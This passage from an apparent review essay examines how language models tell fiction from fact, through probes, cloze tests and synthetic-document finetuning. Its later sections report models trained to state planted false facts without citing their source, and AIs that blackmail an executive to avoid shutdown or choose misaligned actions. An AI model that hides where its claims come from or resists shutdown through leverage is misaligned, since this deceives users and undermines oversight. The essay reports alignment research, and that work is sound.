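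Linear probes could usually recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whoever the author was. The model seems to have computed both and then selected one. If larger models do the same, a model could represent both a novel's answer and an atlas's answer, and its output would depend on the kind of text it inferred it was continuing. However, the tiny models always had a symbol naming the author, while a model processing real text has to infer who is speaking.

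Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a language model can develop a signal for truth without any cues from style. They assume that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to appear after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

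The evidence comes from news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false", so the figures are better evidence of how denials cluster than of how errors do.

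The theoretical argument doesn't depend on those figures. Imagine sequences of two statements, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both statements are correct, and otherwise both answers are drawn at random from A possibilities. A model that knows the facts but ignores the first statement should give the correct second answer a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/A.

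This is the mixture formula again, with a truthful source and a random one. If A is large, checking the first statement reduces the model's loss on the second answer by H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits. The reduction is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on such sequences with ρ at 0.99. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches, and at that point it predicted them confidently even after a false statement. A linear classifier could separate true sequences from false ones using the model's activations only after around 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a false statement.

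The mechanism compares each answer with the one the model has memorised. When the two match, parts of the internal vectors cancel, leaving a shorter vector. A later step rescales vectors to a standard length, which enlarges the remaining signal and makes the next prediction more confident. When the answers don't match, less cancels, so the prediction is less confident.

This comparison, like reasoning from content, can catch the sailor's mistake but not the invented harbour official, because the only answer the model has memorised is the novel's. In these experiments, "true" just means the answer that occurs most often in training.

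Some of this also holds in a full-sized model. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false statements made the correct ending more likely again. The researchers present their mechanism as one way a truth signal could arise, probably not the only one.

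### Consistent errors and realistic inventions

Fiction can be wrong about the world and still be consistent with itself. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models trained to predict text favour the truth in such cases. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets and all followed one false rule in others.

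Krestnikov divided the probability a model gave the correct solution by the combined probability of that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of up to three billion parameters scored 50% or slightly less. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfalls in his main experiment to the wrong solutions being shorter. Correct solutions did prove more probable than those from one false rule of a different design, which corrupted only the first multiplication, but he could not establish why.

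The result depends heavily on the measure. Comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time gave 87% for random errors, because the probability of error is spread over many forms and any single form is usually less likely than the correct solution. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper after finding that they depended on such comparisons. One was that models favour the truth more strongly the longer a false rule takes to describe.

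The mixture formula also predicts 50%. The correct and false solutions followed identical prompts, so nothing indicated which system the model should continue, and an even split was the best available prediction. The experiment therefore shows that prediction alone gives the truth little or no advantage when nothing marks the false system as fiction. It doesn't show that models would fail to keep a consistent fiction apart from fact if it were marked. Frequency had a larger effect than truth. When the false system supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons.

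Invented text can also look exactly like a record. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make up realistic events and write about them as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained several open models on batches in which about 5% of the samples were these documents and the rest ordinary web text. They tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the relevant document.

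Scores rose with training, and larger models scored higher. Scores did not improve in this way when models trained on web text alone. The models learned least from bare outlines listing the people, places and facts of each event, even though they memorised the outlines almost perfectly. Varied documents worked better, which fits the common finding that training on several wordings of a fact helps a model use it. But there were also far fewer outlines, so the models trained on each one more often, and the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

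Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that scores also rose, though somewhat less, on questions about invented events the models had never read about. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's inventions are generally like, which would help them pick out plausible answers. So the improvement isn't a reliable measure of how many facts they absorbed.

These documents are made up, but they don't read as stories, and a model that judges genre by style would class most of them as news or reference material. The questions cover only what happened in the events described, so a model could answer every one correctly whether it took the events to be real or invented.

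## Whether a model knows which things are fictional

A model can answer questions about an invented event correctly whether or not it treats the event as real, so an experimenter has to ask specifically whether it is real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, built a test from simple questions such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?" They wanted to measure how much finetuning on invented documents damages a model's ability to tell what exists, so they first had to establish how well models do without that finetuning. The baseline scores are high, but the questions cover famous fiction and odd-sounding made-up names, neither of which is much like a sailor's remark in a realistic novel.

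### Asking for one word

The test uses cloze questions, in which the model fills a gap. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, gave a model the question about Hogwarts and the start of an answer, "It is", then read off the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The score for an entity e is

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

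Suppose that for Hogwarts the model gives "real" a probability of 0.02 and "fictional" 0.38, with the other 0.60 spread over words such as "a" and "not". Then p(Hogwarts) is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.38) = 0.05. If the model gives "real" 0.45 and "fictional" 0.05 for Eton College, p(Eton) is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90.

Reality separation is the average p for real things minus the average p for fictional or invented ones. With these two schools, it would be 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A model that answers "real" to everything scores 0, so a general preference for one word doesn't raise the score. A model that gave Eton 1.00 and Hogwarts 0.15 would also score 0.85, so readers need both averages to tell whether a low score comes from accepting fiction or from rejecting real things.

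Sutradhar and Roger paired 24 famous fictional things with real ones of the same type, such as Narnia with Namibia and Sherlock Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle. They also paired 24 invented names with real ones, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Its reality separation on famous fiction was 0.992, the difference between averages of 0.994 for the real things and 0.002 for the fictional ones.

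Separation was 0.938 on invented names, which can't have been in the model's training data. The invented names still averaged only 0.008, and most of the drop came from the real things, which averaged 0.946. Many of the real things in this set are obscure, such as the town of Ravenglass and the fossa, a carnivore from Madagascar. It looks as if the model tends to treat any name it has little information about as fictional, whether or not the thing exists.

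Nutter and colleagues tested larger models on 50 real, 49 fictional and 47 made-up names. Qwen3-14B had a separation of 0.85 on famous fictional names and 0.87 on made-up names. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had 0.87 and 0.78, which shows that a larger model isn't always better at rejecting made-up names. These figures aren't comparable with Sutradhar and Roger's because the names and wordings differ.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. Nutter and colleagues tried 15 wordings and kept the seven that worked well on both unmodified models. One of the rejected wordings, "from fiction, or from the real world", separated real from unreal things by only about 5 percentage points. They also dropped five names that Llama had misclassified. These choices are sensible for building a detector of later damage, but they inflate the baselines, and someone who asks the question in their own words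 may get a worse answer.

Another weakness is that the scores covered only a small part of what the models might answer, which makes the baselines look worse than they should. For most of the seven wordings, the two scored answers together typically had less than 5% of the total probability. Nutter and colleagues therefore let the models reply freely and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether each reply treated the thing as real. When unclear replies were excluded, Qwen3-14B treated about 1% of the famous fiction and about 1% of the made-up names as real. Llama did so for about 2% of the famous fiction and 11% of the made-up names.

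### Reading truth from activations

A linear probe gives a way to check without asking the model anything. The researcher shows the model a statement, records the activations at its last word as a list of numbers h, and computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Nutter and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 statements, half of them true, about translations, the sizes of numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied the probes to statements such as "Hogwarts exists in the real world" and "Hogwarts is fictional", reversing the score for the second kind. None of the training statements had to be about fiction. If the probe still works, the model must represent the existence of a thing somewhat as it represents other facts.

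The probes transferred well between ordinary subjects. When the researchers trained them on three kinds of statement and tested them on the fourth, a true statement outscored a false one about 95% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 97% in Llama. Real things outscored fictional and made-up ones only about 84% of the time. In Qwen3-14B, real things scored 76% on average and made-up ones 45%, a much smaller gap than on the cloze questions.

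The test statements explain part of this. Two of the four counted fiction as a kind of existence, including one that the thing "exists in reality, in fiction, or in legend". That is true of both Hogwarts and Eton, so famous fiction was bound to be hard to separate from real things. It doesn't explain the 45% for made-up names, for which the correct answer is the same under all four statements. Perhaps the model doesn't determine whether a thing exists until it is asked, or perhaps a probe trained on cities and arithmetic detects existence poorly.

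A truth probe also doesn't test whether a model has stored a link between a name and fiction, because "Sherlock Holmes is fictional" is just another true sentence. Testing for the link would require training a probe to separate fictional names from equally familiar real ones, then checking whether it works on kinds of fiction absent from its training data.

### How fiction and nonsense affect answers about real things

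In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used a less direct method they call P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). They tested whether a model still accepts true statements after reading a batch of fictional or meaningless ones. They ran the test on 21 open models with 3 to 73 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

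Each subject had true statements ("The city of Surat is located in India") and false ones (Palembang is in the Dominican Republic). The fictional statements used names from existing fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the undersea town in a children's cartoon, or Roald Dahl's "snozzberry". The synthetic statements used new names generated by a program, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and the researchers removed any they found to exist. One set of synthetic names followed the letter patterns of names in the true and false statements, and another followed those in the fictional statements. Dies and colleagues classify all fictional and synthetic statements as neither true nor false about the real world.

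In the main experiment, they put 100 statements of one kind in the prompt, followed by a true statement, and had the model choose between "true", "false" and "neither true nor false". The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the model had accepted without the extra text but no longer called true with it. If a model accepts 80 true statements at first and only 40 of those afterwards, its rate is 0.5. The median rates across models were:

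| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, patterned on true and false statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, patterned on fictional statements | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, only those correct within the fiction | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Familiar fiction therefore disturbed the models' answers much less than unfamiliar invention. The difference was smaller for medicines. The order stayed much the same with 20 or 50 statements in the prompt, and when the baseline was a prompt full of true statements instead of an empty one. The models tended to retract answers about shaky items, such as rare words ("nard"), ambiguous place names (Lima, Ohio) and loose categories ("A violin is a string").

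The bottom row shows that fictional statements consistent with their own canon disrupted the models less than the full fictional set, which also included statements that are wrong within the fiction. This suggests that the models retain something about what happens in these stories as well as recognising the names.

Dies and colleagues' measure of "retraction" doesn't establish that a model has lost a belief, because it counts "false" and "neither true nor false" alike. A hundred sentences about places like Norminsk could lead a model to infer that it is continuing a quiz about an imaginary world, where "neither" is a reasonable answer even about Surat. It could still place Surat in India when asked normally.

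The researchers also ran a version with probes. They relabelled the fictional or synthetic statements as true, retrained a probe on the new labels, and counted retractions, the true statements that the probe no longer classed as true. This changes only the boundary that the probe draws through the model's activations, not the model itself. Retraction rates stayed below 0.08, and which relabelling caused more retractions depended on the subject. Summed over all the models, relabelling fiction caused 271 retractions about cities, against 97 and 112 for the two synthetic sets. For medicines, it caused fewer, 237 against 384 and 396, and for word meanings there was little difference. With a simpler probe, the synthetic statements caused more retractions for cities too. The evidence that unfamiliar invention is more disruptive therefore comes mainly from the prompting experiment.

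### A link to fiction or mere familiarity

Unlike Norminsk, Bikini Bottom probably appeared in the model's training data, and much of that text made clear that the place is fictional. If the model associates Bikini Bottom with fiction, it can disregard the statement and still answer questions about real cities. But familiarity alone could have the same effect, because a prompt full of known names resembles ordinary text, while one full of unknown names resembles nonsense.

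Dies and colleagues favour familiarity as the explanation, though they say they can't fully isolate it. They measured it roughly by the probability that a model gave to the key words in each statement. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the key words of fictional city statements were nearly eight times as probable as those of synthetic ones. For medicines, the ratio was less than two, and the retraction rates also differed less clearly. This fits the familiarity explanation, but it fits a link to fiction about as well, because a model that has rarely read about an imaginary drug has had little chance to learn that it is imaginary.

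The cloze results distinguish better between the two explanations. Holmes is surely at least as familiar as Conan Doyle, so a model that relied on familiarity alone would label both as real. But the famous fictional things in Sutradhar and Roger's test averaged 0.002, so Holmes can't have scored above about 0.06, and by the same arithmetic Conan Doyle can't have scored below about 0.84. The model must therefore be using more than familiarity to tell them apart.

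For famous fiction, the evidence favours something like the associative link that Gander and colleagues propose for people over reasoning from content. A model could associate Hogwarts with magic and conclude that no such school exists, but this is less plausible for Elizabeth Bennet and Atticus Finch, who do nothing impossible in their novels. Both were on Nutter and colleagues' list, and Qwen3-14B put every fictional name on that list below 50%. The cloze question also requires the answer in the next word, so the model cannot reason in writing first.

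No such link can exist for "orrenite", because the model has read nothing about it. "Fictional" must therefore come from either the sound of the name or its unfamiliarity. People reason similarly when they conclude that a city doesn't exist because they would have heard of it. This rule works well for oceans and national capitals but poorly for small towns and minor officials.

The choice of names makes the rule look better than it is. Nutter and colleagues checked each invented name on the web to be sure it matched nothing real, and names that pass such a check tend to be strange, like "Lorynka Sevelle" and "Xelytic Reasoner". Models gave more credence to plainer names. Before any finetuning, Qwen3-14B gave an average of 25% to "Nexus Research", a made-up company, and its AI model "PRISM-4", and Llama gave them 38.5%. A fairer test would pair obscure real people with invented ones whose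 names are just as ordinary.

### Answering questions about things that don't exist

A model that can identify an invention when asked to may not do so when the question is about something else. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found an early sign of this in 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families. Each model made up concepts in 17 academic subjects and wrote multiple-choice questions about them, marking one of four answers as correct. For example, GPT-4o made up a "Zorban faith" and asked which celestial event heralds the return of its Enlightened Sage. All the models then answered all 8,840 questions.

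These questions have no right answer, and guessing would match the marked answer 25% of the time. For half of the questions, the model that wrote them first wrote a textbook paragraph about the concept, which the answering models never saw. When the models answered, they matched the marked answer on 86% of the questions written with a paragraph and 54% of those written without one. Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models.

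Zhou and colleagues couldn't fully explain the agreement. In most models' paragraph-based questions, the marked answer was usually the longest, but always choosing the longest would score below 86%. Older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, did little better than chance, while recent small models did well even without finetuning. The researchers suspect that similar pretraining text causes the agreement. A model can do well on questions about an invention it has never read about, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues also observed with their made-up news events.

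The models seldom responded that the concepts didn't exist. Claude 3 Opus was the most cautious, answering only 44% of the questions written without a paragraph, but it answered 87% of those written from one. The other models hardly ever refused questions written from a paragraph. Zhou and colleagues then added a fifth option, that the question has no answer because the concept doesn't exist. They also showed the models the textbook paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. The models identified the concepts as invented much more often when asked directly than when they had to choose the fifth option.

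Part of that gap may come from the set-up. The direct question gave the models a whole paragraph to judge, while the quiz question gave only a few lines. The main quiz also told them to answer with only a letter, and a student with those instructions would guess too. So a model may have answered without accepting the Zorban faith as real. Still, the results show that a model's ability to recognise an invention often has no effect on its answer unless the question raises the issue. The readers in Marsh and Fazio's experiments behaved similarly. The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may object more often.

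### When the name gives no clue

All these tests depend on invented names or concepts, but much of what a reader could wrongly take from fiction concerns real things. Asking a model whether the Atlantic is real or fictional would not show how it treats the sailor's claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Satire has the same problem, since a satirical article about a real politician may contain no invented names.

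Legends are also awkward to label "real" or "fictional". Sutradhar and Roger count Atlantis as fiction and pair it with Pompeii, and Nutter and colleagues do the same with Excalibur. A forced choice between the two labels gives the expected answer in both cases, but it hides the difference between stories people told as fiction and stories they passed on as history.

For these cases, the experimenter has to ask about claims instead of names, with separate questions about whether each claim is true and whether it comes from a story. The second question matters because none of the tests above involves source monitoring. A model can call Atticus Finch fictional without being able to name the novel, just as people can call unicorns fictional without being able to name a source.

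Neither reasoning from content nor a link to fiction is likely to help a model recognise that the minor harbour official of 1840 is fictional. A model that has never read the novel may still call him fictional because it doesn't recognise his name. Training on the novel makes the name familiar, which removes the only cue that led to the right answer.

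## What training on invented documents does to a model's beliefs and behaviour

A single novel is a tiny share of a model's training text, so researchers who want a model to accept something false finetune it on thousands of invented documents that all agree. This technique is called synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Researchers mostly use it in safety research, for example to see how a model behaves when it wrongly believes that nobody is testing it. SDF is also useful for studying source monitoring, because the researchers know exactly which documents taught the model a claim and that all of them are made up.

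### How researchers implant a claim

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) begins with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, including background and consequences. In one, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention this, such as textbooks and news articles. It then proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them once. This produces about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each.

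The researchers put a short tag in front of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then take a model that has already been trained to answer questions and train it to predict this text, as in pretraining. They keep the original weights fixed and train only an adapter, a smaller set of numbers added to those weights.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and others were false versions of earlier events. A third group was technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were egregiously false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

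### How deeply the model holds the claim

A model that repeats "450°F" may have learned little more than the phrase. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave their models tasks that depend on the claim indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment budget. Another model judged whether each response was consistent with the false claim or the truth. Except on the egregious claims, the SDF models often used what they had learned, but so did the original model when a persuasive prompt told it the same thing.

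When the researchers told the SDF models that they had been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles, the models abandoned their false claims only slightly more often. The prompted model abandoned them much more. The SDF models also mostly maintained their claims through a four-turn debate with another model, and often argued that it should accept them. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference in Qwen3-32B. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

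Most SDF models probably weren't just pretending to believe the claims they were trained on. Slocum and colleagues compared them with the original model, which they told to pretend that a claim was true. The original model did so convincingly on direct questions, but did poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. Most SDF models held up much better.

SDF implanted the egregious claims less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Rapp and colleagues' readers similarly did better when they had to correct a story as they read. Overall, the higher the probability the original model had assigned to a false answer, the more deeply SDF implanted it. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

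The evidence from inside the models is mixed. Linear probes trained on general knowledge classed most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. That test is weak, because the prompted model passed it too. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, trained probes to separate true from false, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes identified most of the implanted false claims as false. They missed only the most plausible ones, namely all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

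The activations usually contain something that sets an implanted falsehood apart. One probe that Slocum and colleagues examined relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This could be a trace of epistemic status, with the model storing the claim a little like a supposition, but they suspect the cause is that the synthetic documents contain unusually many words expressing surprise. Whatever the cause, the trace did not stop the models from using the claims.

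### Whether it matters who makes the claim

To test whether the models gave more weight to credible sources, Slocum and colleagues wrote versions of the documents that attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The attribution made no difference to how well the models learned the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but it also changed much else about the documents.

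Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models learned less from text with an unreliable tag, but earlier training had rewarded them for treating the tags differently. Here, the model would have had to apply what it had already learned about reputations without that training.

Agreement between the documents mattered much more than their realism. Even drafts with unfilled gaps such as "[Name Here]" improved most when the researchers made them more consistent and more direct. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased the model's use of a claim in reasoning about distantly related questions. The model apparently treated the 40,000 documents as many separate sources, whereas a person who learned that one office had produced them all would count them as roughly one. Only shared quirks of style in the training data indicated the common origin.

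### Belief in unrelated fiction

The finetuning can also affect things the documents never mention. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on documents about Nexus Research, the made-up company, and its AI model PRISM-4. Each set described an AI with one unusual habit, such as promoting itself or bringing up animal welfare, and was meant to give the trained model the same habit.

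As intended, training led Qwen3-14B to treat the invented company and its AI as real, with an average probability of 95%. But the model's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in *Blade Runner*, is real also rose from 3% to 53%, and its probability for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. Nutter and colleagues call this loss of separation between real and unreal things "reality drift".

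When the models could reply freely, training seemed to do less damage to their judgement of famous fiction. Qwen3-14B treated about 30% of the famous fictional things as real, but still accepted 58% of the made-up ones. Before training, it accepted about 1% of each. These figures exclude unclear replies.

Linear probes gave a different result again. The gap between real and made-up things shrank from 30 points to 10, mostly because the score for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The training seems to have blurred the model's distinction between real and made-up things more than it made it treat fictional characters such as Harry Potter as real.

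The amount of drift depends on the documents and the training. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. Reality separation fell from 0.992 to 0.925 on famous fiction and much further, from 0.938 to 0.620, on invented names. This would make sense if models recognise famous fiction by a stored link and invented names by their unfamiliarity, because the new documents present many unfamiliar details as fact.

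### Training the earlier version of the model

Nutter and colleagues suspected that SDF was damaging what the model had learned after pretraining, when its developers turned it into an assistant. If so, it should help to train the base model, the version that has only been pretrained, and transfer the result. They call this grafting. If Δ is the change in the weights that the documents produce in the base model, then

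grafted model = finished model + Δ = base model + Δ + (finished model − base model).

Suppose that one weight is 2.0 in the base model and 2.5 in the finished one. If training the base model on the documents moves the weight to 2.1, then Δ is 0.1 and the grafted weight is 2.6. The documents never act on the finished model directly, and its developers don't have to repeat their later training. The results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over the four habits where they apply, were:

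| Measure | Before SDF | SDF on the finished model | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Tyrell Corporation is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Chance that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Chance that Nexus Research and its AI are real | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Reality separation, famous fiction | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Reality separation, made-up names | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Strength of the intended habit, out of 100 | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

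Grafting also preserved more of the model's preferences. When Qwen3-14B chose between pairs of items, the average strength of its preferences fell from 65 to 33 out of 100 after ordinary SDF, but only to 45 after grafting.

In Llama, grafting kept separation on made-up names at 0.66, against 0.23 for ordinary SDF. But it also taught the intended habit less well, with a score of 42.5, compared with 74.6 for ordinary SDF and 27.2 before training. A method that teaches less can be expected to damage less, so part of grafting's advantage may come from weaker learning. Nutter and colleagues addressed much of this objection in another experiment, where they implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B and compared the grafted model with an earlier checkpoint from the ordinary run that believed the claims about equally (82% and 84%). Separation on made-up names was 0.81 with grafting and 0.60 without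 it.

Grafting is meant to imitate training the base model on the documents and then turning it into an assistant from scratch. Nutter and colleagues ran that full process once, with a shortened version of the assistant training. The resulting model believed in the target company and its AI, but gave made-up names only 5 points more credence than a comparison model that had never seen the documents. Finetuning the finished comparison model on the documents raised its credence in made-up names to 61%, and grafting raised it to 50%, so grafting avoided only about a third of the drift in this case. Ordinary SDF also cut the model's score on school arithmetic from 82% to 3%.

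A model can therefore learn to believe in one invented company and still recognise other inventions. The drift seems to depend mostly on when the training happens. Across saved versions of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, adapters trained before the model learned to follow instructions did little harm to reality separation, while those trained at any later stage did much more. This is mildly reassuring about invented records in ordinary pretraining text, because models see that text before they are trained to be assistants.

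### Marking the documents with a tag

Slocum and colleagues put a tag in front of their documents for a different purpose, to keep the models from bringing up the implanted subject in conversations that had little to do with it. Models trained without the tag or the added web pages did this, and some could name the subject when asked what they had recently been finetuned on. They named it about as often whether the researchers called the information true or false. These models seem to have had some trace of what they had recently learned, but no sign of whether it was reliable.

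During training, the tag is part of the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict it. The model can learn to predict this subject after the tag and less often elsewhere. Together, the tag and the web pages almost eliminated the models' ability to name what they had been trained on, but did not much weaken their belief in it.

Nutter and colleagues found that the tag also reduces reality drift. In ordinary SDF on Qwen3-14B, it lowered the average chance the model gave to famous fiction being real from 52% to 26%, and to made-up names being real from 59% to 28%. The unmodified model gives about 6% for each. With grafting, the tag lowered the averages to 16% for famous fiction and 10% for made-up names. But it also weakened the intended habit, by 13 points out of 100 in ordinary SDF and by 10 with grafting.

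The model probably ties part of what it learns to the tag. Ordinary conversations don't contain the tag, so both the damage and the habit show up less in them. The tag roughly marks where the documents came from, but carries no information about whether they are true. Developers face the same trade-off if they want a model to learn from labelled text and use what it learned everywhere.

### Training a model not to name its source

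Ordinary SDF requires training a new model for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked slot in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the slot before each document. Then they put new facts in the slot and questioned the model as usual.

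The original model sometimes went along with a false fact in its prompt, but then it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. For most purposes, a user would want this. Sutradhar and Roger counted it as failure because they wanted the model to assert the fact as its own knowledge. By their measure, the original model succeeded on 9% of simple questions. Training on documents about 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on documents about 10,000 facts raised it to 86%.

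In one example, the prompt states that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asks how old the company is. The trained model's written reasoning describes this as something it remembers, then uses the date to calculate the company's age. Marsh and colleagues' readers made a similar mistake when they believed they had already known answers that they had read in a story. Unlike the model, which still had the claim in its prompt, the readers had to recall the story.

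Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, or finetuning on scored answers. A response scored 1 if it treated the false fact as true and never named the prompt as the source, even in the written reasoning. Otherwise it scored 0, even if it accurately stated where the fact came from. This training further reduced attribution to the prompt on new facts and new kinds of question. It was designed to suppress source monitoring, whereas people usually lose track of sources through accidents of memory.

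It is less clear how much the model has lost beyond the habit of mentioning the source. Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of doubt with a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Just after the original model read a false fact, the lens's top ten words at each layer included an average of about 0.53 words such as "false" or "wrong", against 0.01 after a true fact. After the document training, both figures were about 0.01. The trained model also maintained the false fact through two rounds of objections in 47% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original.

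But the trained models still responded differently depending on where a statement appeared. They used almost none of these words when false statements were in the slot, but still used some when the same statements were elsewhere in the system prompt, though far fewer than the original model did. The models had come to treat the slot as a mark of trust, so they must still register which text is inside it, even if they no longer report this. The researchers warn that the reinforcement learning may have taught the model to stop mentioning the slot without changing what it believes. Asking the model directly whether a fact was in its prompt would help settle this.

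Attribution to the prompt was also harder to remove in some cases. The models cited the prompt more often for events dated after their training data ended, presumably because they had no knowledge of their own to confuse with the prompt's content. Document training made the larger Qwen3.6-27B act on about 90% of the new facts, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

### Whether stories about AI change how AI behaves

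Fiction could influence a model's behaviour even if the model correctly identified it as fiction. An assistant's replies are predictions of what an AI assistant would write, and much of the pretraining text about AI characters is science fiction. A model could classify HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as fictional and still draw on the character when it continues a scene about an AI facing shutdown.

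In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI has such an effect by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. These documents included research papers, news articles and science fiction. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned (contrary to what its developers or users would want).

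| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, whose effect was small, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% and 51% may reflect little more than the lack of a firm preference. The result is therefore stronger evidence that text about AI can teach a model to behave well than that dark stories teach it to behave badly.

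The benefit lasted through later training. After Tice and colleagues trained all the models as assistants and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on examples of badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

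Anthropic has reached similar conclusions about its own models. In one test, an AI managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think models blackmail the executive because they take the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and fall back on what pretraining taught them about AI characters, probably through science fiction. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

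To reduce blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories in which an AI follows the principles Anthropic has set out for Claude. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail. Finetuning on them together with documents about the principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were clearly fictional. Kutasov and colleagues think it helps that a narrator can describe a character's reasons, but they don't know which features matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

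Training on good stories helped, but that doesn't establish that bad ones caused the problem. In the same work, training on conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma, with no stories about AI, reduced misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to about 1%. The filtering experiment is better evidence about causes, since removing text about AI lowered misaligned choices. But the filter removed news and safety research along with fiction, so the experiment can't show that the fiction was responsible. Researchers could test this by training one model on novels and another on news reports that describe the same AI behaviour.

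It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents about Claude's principles survived reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on similar documents. Before it learned to follow instructions, it never resorted to blackmail, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. After all the later training, the rates were 32.5% and 45%, so most of the benefit had gone. The two results may differ because the later training differed. Grafting the effect of the documents onto the fully trained comparison model cut its rate to 0.2%, but that model had no further training that could weaken the effect.

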